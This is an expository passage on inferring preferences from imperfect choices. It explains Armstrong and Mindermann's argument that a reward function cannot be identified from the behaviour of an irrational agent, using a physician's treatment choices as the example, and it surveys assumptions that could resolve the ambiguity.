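These equations are correct only if the noise model is correct. Suppose the agent's errors are lapses of attention that occur 11.9% of the time, whatever the stakes. The agent then chooses the better option 88.1% of the time on both menus, and the logit model implies that both differences equal 2λ. The solution is c₁ = 4λ and c₂ = 6λ, about 3° from the true direction. On the menu {(1.4, 0), (0, 1)}, choosing by this estimate gives (0, 1), with a regret of 0.04.

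Habits can do far more damage. If an attending orders (1, 0) from the first menu 88.1% of the time out of a habit learned in medical school, the model implies that (1, 0) is better by 0.2 when it is actually worse by 0.2. More data would only make the learner more confident in this error.

### When nobody knows how the agent errs

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without assuming anything about a person's errors. They describe the person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

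Drug B's selection over drug A and waiting, for example, has all these explanations:

| Objective | How the attending chooses | Best treatment under that objective | Regret against the best action for recommending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Takes the best option | B | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | Takes the worst option | A | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | Follows a fixed protocol | A | 0.4 |
| (0, 0) | Follows a fixed protocol | All equal | 0 |

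Regret against the best action therefore can't be determined, because it depends on which explanation is true. Observing more menus doesn't help if the protocol covers every menu. Better menus can remove most of the ambiguity about a perfect agent's objective, but here every objective remains possible even if we know exactly how the agent behaves.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how large the regret can be. For any policy the learner follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose there are two options, each worth between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. The learner must recommend one of them at most half the time. If that option is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, the learner's expected regret is at least 1.

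This ambiguity matters because the objectives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) can predict identical behaviour but lead to different treatment recommendations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, notes that in physics, if two theories make identical predictions, we can use either.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few short operations turn a description of the behaviour into a degenerate explanation, such as a zero reward with a fixed protocol, so degenerate explanations are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is probably more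 complex. Reversing both the reward and the planner also produces an explanation with the opposite reward and nearly the same complexity.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but that term has no agreed definition.

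### Ways out, and what each assumes

All the ways of recovering an objective from imperfect choices add an assumption that the choices themselves can't confirm.

The logit model assumes that people make fewer errors when more is at stake, which rules out both the reversed explanation and the fixed protocol. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fits some human data better than perfect rationality does, but warn that systematic errors make its inferences wrong.

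Other researchers model particular biases. Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. A patient who keeps postponing a test might not value it, or might value it but procrastinate. An analyst whose model includes procrastination can compare the two explanations. This works only if the model includes the person's bias.

A learner can also estimate the planner from tasks in which it knows what the person wants, if it assumes that the person errs in the same way in tasks where it doesn't. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

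One can also assume that the agent is nearly optimal, so that Δ is small. The resident can then compute how much value the attending would have lost under each candidate objective, and reject those for which the loss is implausibly large. In the table above, this would count against (1, 0), under which choosing drug B loses 0.4, but it wouldn't rule out (0, 0), under which no choice loses anything.

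Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They infer that people share assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, and propose building such assumptions into the learner.

A learner that only has to match the agent's actual choices needs none of this. Recommending drug B has zero regret against the actual choice under all four objectives in the table, and gradient descent's 4√T bound holds for every objective at once. But a learner with only this guarantee may repeat the attending's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming people among the main reasons to learn a reward instead of imitating behaviour.
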